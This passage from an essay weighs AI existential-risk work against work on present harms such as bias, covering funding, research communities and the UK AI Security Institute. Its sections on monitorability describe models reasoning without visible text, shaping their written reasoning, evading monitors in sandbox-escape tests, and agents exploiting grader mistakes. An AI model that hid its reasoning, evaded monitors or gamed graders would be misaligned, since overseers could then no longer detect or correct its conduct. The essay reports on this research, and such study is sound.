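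No leading laboratory agreed to pause in 2023, so the pauses of 2026 are some evidence that institutions have become more willing to act. AISI also corrected its tests faster than many public bodies have corrected biased systems. But each organisation was responding to a specific failure it had already seen, and the OpenAI pause lasted 11 days. A company might behave differently if the danger were still hypothetical, or if it had to stop for years while its rivals continued.

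Developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. OpenAI's safety cases depend heavily on monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A developer typically has a second AI model monitor an agent by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out while it works. If the reasoning mentions a plan to break into a website, the monitor can block the next step or alert a person.

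OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The paper examines two abilities that make monitoring harder, though it calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability. One is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which could allow a model to leave out an incriminating step. Models that had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other models could both increase control over the written reasoning.

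AISI has found the same trend in its tests of new models. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, that people's ability to oversee AI would probably erode without intervention. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told agents to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

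AISI made a prediction in May and had test results that bore it out by December, which is evidence against the claim that researchers working on existential risk have nothing to measure. But the results count against technical tractability, because they concern monitoring, one of the main tools developers have. Unlike a corrected label in hospital software, monitoring may well stop working as models become more capable, so developers have to find new methods just to keep the oversight they have. Defenders against prompt injection have a similar problem, since better models also make better attackers. In this respect, security resembles existential risk more than it resembles bias.

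Extra effort on monitoring could still be worth a lot. OpenAI found that some training choices affect how easy a model is to monitor, so a company could in principle choose differently. But the organisation that has to act would again lose out, because some of the same choices make models more capable. Nobody has yet seen how well any of these safeguards work against a model that could cause a catastrophe. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, so the safeguards' record so far is little help in estimating what another year of work on them would achieve.

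## Whether the two agendas compete or overlap

A donor who spends $10 million on monitoring AI agents cannot spend the same money on lawyers for wrongly flagged claimants, and in that sense any two causes compete. Many critics of the focus on existential risk make the stronger claim that talk of extinction reduces the total attention, money and legislation that society gives to present harms. This could be false even though every donor has to choose, because the talk might attract donors and voters who would otherwise have ignored AI.

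### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, points out that existential risk from AI had by then become a topic in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument from the editorial and similar articles:

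1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype about AI and investment in it. It leads technology executives to dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks. It leads politicians to aim legislation at AI that may exist one day.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does now.
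3. Therefore, it distracts people from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. They attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money the executives already had, and note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down risks. They also find little evidence that companies prefer to talk about the future. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom,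 signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The point about investment is reasonable, but it shows only that nobody has demonstrated the effect. The point about companies depends on a few anecdotes. The Californian example is out of date. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a plan for users who mention suicide. In that legislature, at least, a law on extreme risks did not prevent one on a present harm.

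Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always a fixed quantity, and concern about extinction might lead people to look at other dangers from AI too. They cite evidence that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after existential risk became prominent, and that funders kept supporting organisations that work on those harms. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to clean biased and toxic text out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that a waste of effort.

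One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so readers may want to check the paper's judgements carefully. But suspicions about motives apply to both sides. The critics say that talk of extinction suits the AI industry, yet Nick Clegg, when he ran global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions.

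### What headlines do to public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and the opening lines of their articles about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

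For the most part, people who had read about extinction did not rate immediate harms as less serious than the control group did, which counts against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

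One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in the third experiment, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. Participants also considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

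The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's opinions within minutes, but budgets and laws work differently. A participant could give both kinds of risk the highest rating, while a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to leave the other out. A newspaper editor has a similar choice, since an article about extinction may take the space of one about welfare fraud models. Legislators also listen to lobbyists, donors and officials, whose views may differ from those of online survey participants. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes describes the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

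### Two research fields that rarely meet

Researchers who study the two agendas usually call the fields "AI safety" and "AI ethics". AI safety includes a lot of ordinary engineering as well as work on existential risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in the two fields work together. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords typical of each field, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

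Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9 percent of pairs from different fields were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

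The gap is real, but the 83 percent figure overstates it. About 51 percent of authors in the network used keywords from both fields, so a slight majority did not belong purely to either. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between them. But with random labels the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the co-authorship pattern of the whole network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

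In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how papers on AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. A language model scored how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers did neither to any great extent. Of the rest, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without discussing the disagreement, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 rejected the other field's whole approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach.

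Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4 percent "disengaged" and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields. Their scores cannot show that anyone refused, because someone writing about a topic such as noisy sensor data has no particular reason to mention the dispute. The scores are also uncertain, because the model and the two researchers agreed only moderately until the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

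Neither study measures competition. Researchers who never meet may draw on separate grants and students, in which case the growth of one field takes nothing from the other. The separation does waste effort, because researchers in the two fields often study the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups worry about misleading benchmarks, decisions nobody can explain, systems that fail when conditions change, and weak oversight. Researchers in both fields also try to find out what people value and to make AI systems act accordingly.

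### Who pays for each agenda

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that it directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and that its giving had grown by over 50 percent in a year. Those causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so the total is only an upper limit on its funding for AI work.

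Present harms have large funders too. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced in October 2025 that ten American foundations would spend $500 million over five years. Humanity AI's scope, which includes education, the arts, labour and democracy, is broader than the four concerns. It has also started slowly. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the first grants from Humanity AI's shared fund came to $8 million, with another $10 million set aside for an open call. In Europe, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*, 17 funders supported 60 organisations in 27 countries, and some of these organisations take companies and governments to court.

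Foundations made a large new commitment to the public-interest side two years after talk of extinction reached governments, which would be surprising if that talk had made them lose interest, though these figures do not show which agenda has more money. The two agendas also have largely different donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations supported civil rights long before they took an interest in AI, and their money would probably not have gone to research on misaligned AI otherwise. But nobody can observe how much they would have given if the extinction debate had never happened.

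### How a British institute dropped bias

Competition between the two agendas is easiest to see within a single organisation with limited staff. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI completely. Matt Clifford, who helped organise that month's international AI safety summit, told a House of Commons committee that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk.

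On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, insisted that its work would not change. His department told the technology news site UKTN that these subjects had never been priorities for the institute, according to *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the announcement of the institute's original launch, though the institute could have had these risks in its remit and done little about them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’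 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Kyle said in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement made ten days after the institute's change of name, that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, partly through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government offered up to £400,000 in total when it opened the competition in 2023. The institute's parent department, DSIT, planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. These figures leave out some spending on bias, since other public bodies, including the data protection regulator, also work on it, but the difference is still very large.

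The critics are right that bias lost its place in an important institution, but it was displaced mainly by national security and crime. The announcement listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and criminals already use AI for the last two. Kyle also left open the possibility that the danger might come from the models themselves, so the institute did not give up work on loss of control. If ministers had never worried about extreme risks, the money would not necessarily have gone to work on bias, since the Treasury could have spent it on hospitals or other services.

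Talk of extinction had no obvious part in some of the most serious recent setbacks for work on bias. In his order against disparate-impact enforcement, President Trump objected to the legal doctrine itself, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems mainly because technical standards were late. There is some support for a narrow version of the distraction argument, that an organisation that turns to extreme risks may drop its work on bias, but the evidence for the general version is weak.

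### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers think the two agendas are parts of one problem. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. If the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century were 1 percent, and fake videos and automated propaganda raised it to 1.1 percent by making crises harder to calm, AI would have added a tenth of a percentage point of existential risk without any machine pursuing goals of its own. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were particularly concerned with how AI changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and how it affects the information people rely on. Their argument does not require AI more advanced than what existed in 2022.

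Kasirzadeh developed a similar idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She calls a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, a decisive risk. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption. Each harm weakens society's ability to absorb the next, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

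This view is most persuasive when applied to institutions. Any plan to prevent a catastrophe depends on regulators who learn of problems in time and can make powerful organisations stop, and present harms test whether regulators can do both. Britain's data protection regulator learned late of the bias in the police database, and the Australian government learned late of the Medicare breach. A state that cannot make a police force keep a fair setting will probably have even more trouble making a rich AI company abandon a dangerous model. Fixing these weaknesses would help present victims and might also give people practice at controlling later systems.

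The longer chain of causes is mostly untested. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal ruined families and brought down a government, but the country held an election and carried on. Some harms also have much stronger links to catastrophe than others. Mass surveillance or the concentration of power could plausibly help make a dictatorship permanent. Hospital software that overlooks sick Black patients does serious harm but does not make nuclear war noticeably more likely. Ranking present harms by their contribution to existential risk would therefore put some grave injustices near the bottom. People who argue from justice could not accept that ranking, because they think the victims are owed a remedy whether or not the harm threatens civilisation.

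### The same fault at two scales

The two agendas can also be seen as one problem because the same technical fault appears in small and large systems. The software that ranked hospital patients used cost as a proxy for their need for care, and the grading of OpenAI's agents may have used correct answers as a proxy for honestly obtained ones. In each case, the harm arises where the proxy differs from the real goal.

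The fault becomes more dangerous in an agent because an agent searches for actions that score well. The hospital software only made predictions, and a faster computer would not have made its label any worse. Suppose that one in every 1,000 ways of completing a task breaks the rules without the grader noticing, and that these shortcuts score higher than honest work. An agent that tries *k* ways at random finds at least one shortcut with probability

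P(shortcut) = 1 − 0.999^*k*

If one in every thousand ways of doing a task exploits a mistake in the grading, an agent that tries ten ways at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a mistake, and one that tries 5,000 has more than a 99 percent chance. A more capable agent can try more ways, so it is more likely to exploit a mistake even if the grader has not changed. People who worry about extinction fear that a far more capable system would find nearly every such mistake, including some that its developers could not correct afterwards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly suggest that researchers could place algorithmic bias and loss of control on one continuum, along which people have less and less say over what happens to them.

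### Where the remedies differ

Problems that share a fault may still need different remedies. Records of illness provided a better label for the hospital software, but nobody has a comparable record of whether an agent obtained each of its answers honestly. A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups, so an agent that broke into every website regardless of its owner could pass one. Blocking an AI model's access to the internet, in turn, would not have helped the patients whom the hospital software overlooked.

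Remedies can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that training a model to both protect privacy and resist attack is harder than training it to do either alone. They recommend studying such conflicts systematically and asking who is harmed by them.

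The sharpest conflict may be over open-weight models. They make people less dependent on a few large companies, but nobody can recall them after release. Releasing a model in stages can ease the conflict, but a government that considers a model too dangerous to publish still has to decide whether to ban its release.

The agendas overlap most in accountability. Independent auditors with access to a company's records could look for both unfair treatment and agents that exceed their permissions. A duty to report incidents promptly would have helped in both the British police case and the Australian one, and protection for whistleblowers could expose a concealed bias or escape. Researchers have given this overlap uneven attention. Among the papers that tried to connect the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed the knowledge and legal powers that public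 oversight needs, compared with one of the 21 from AI ethics. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that rejected the safety field's approach also discussed these needs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who disagree completely about extinction could still support some of the same laws.
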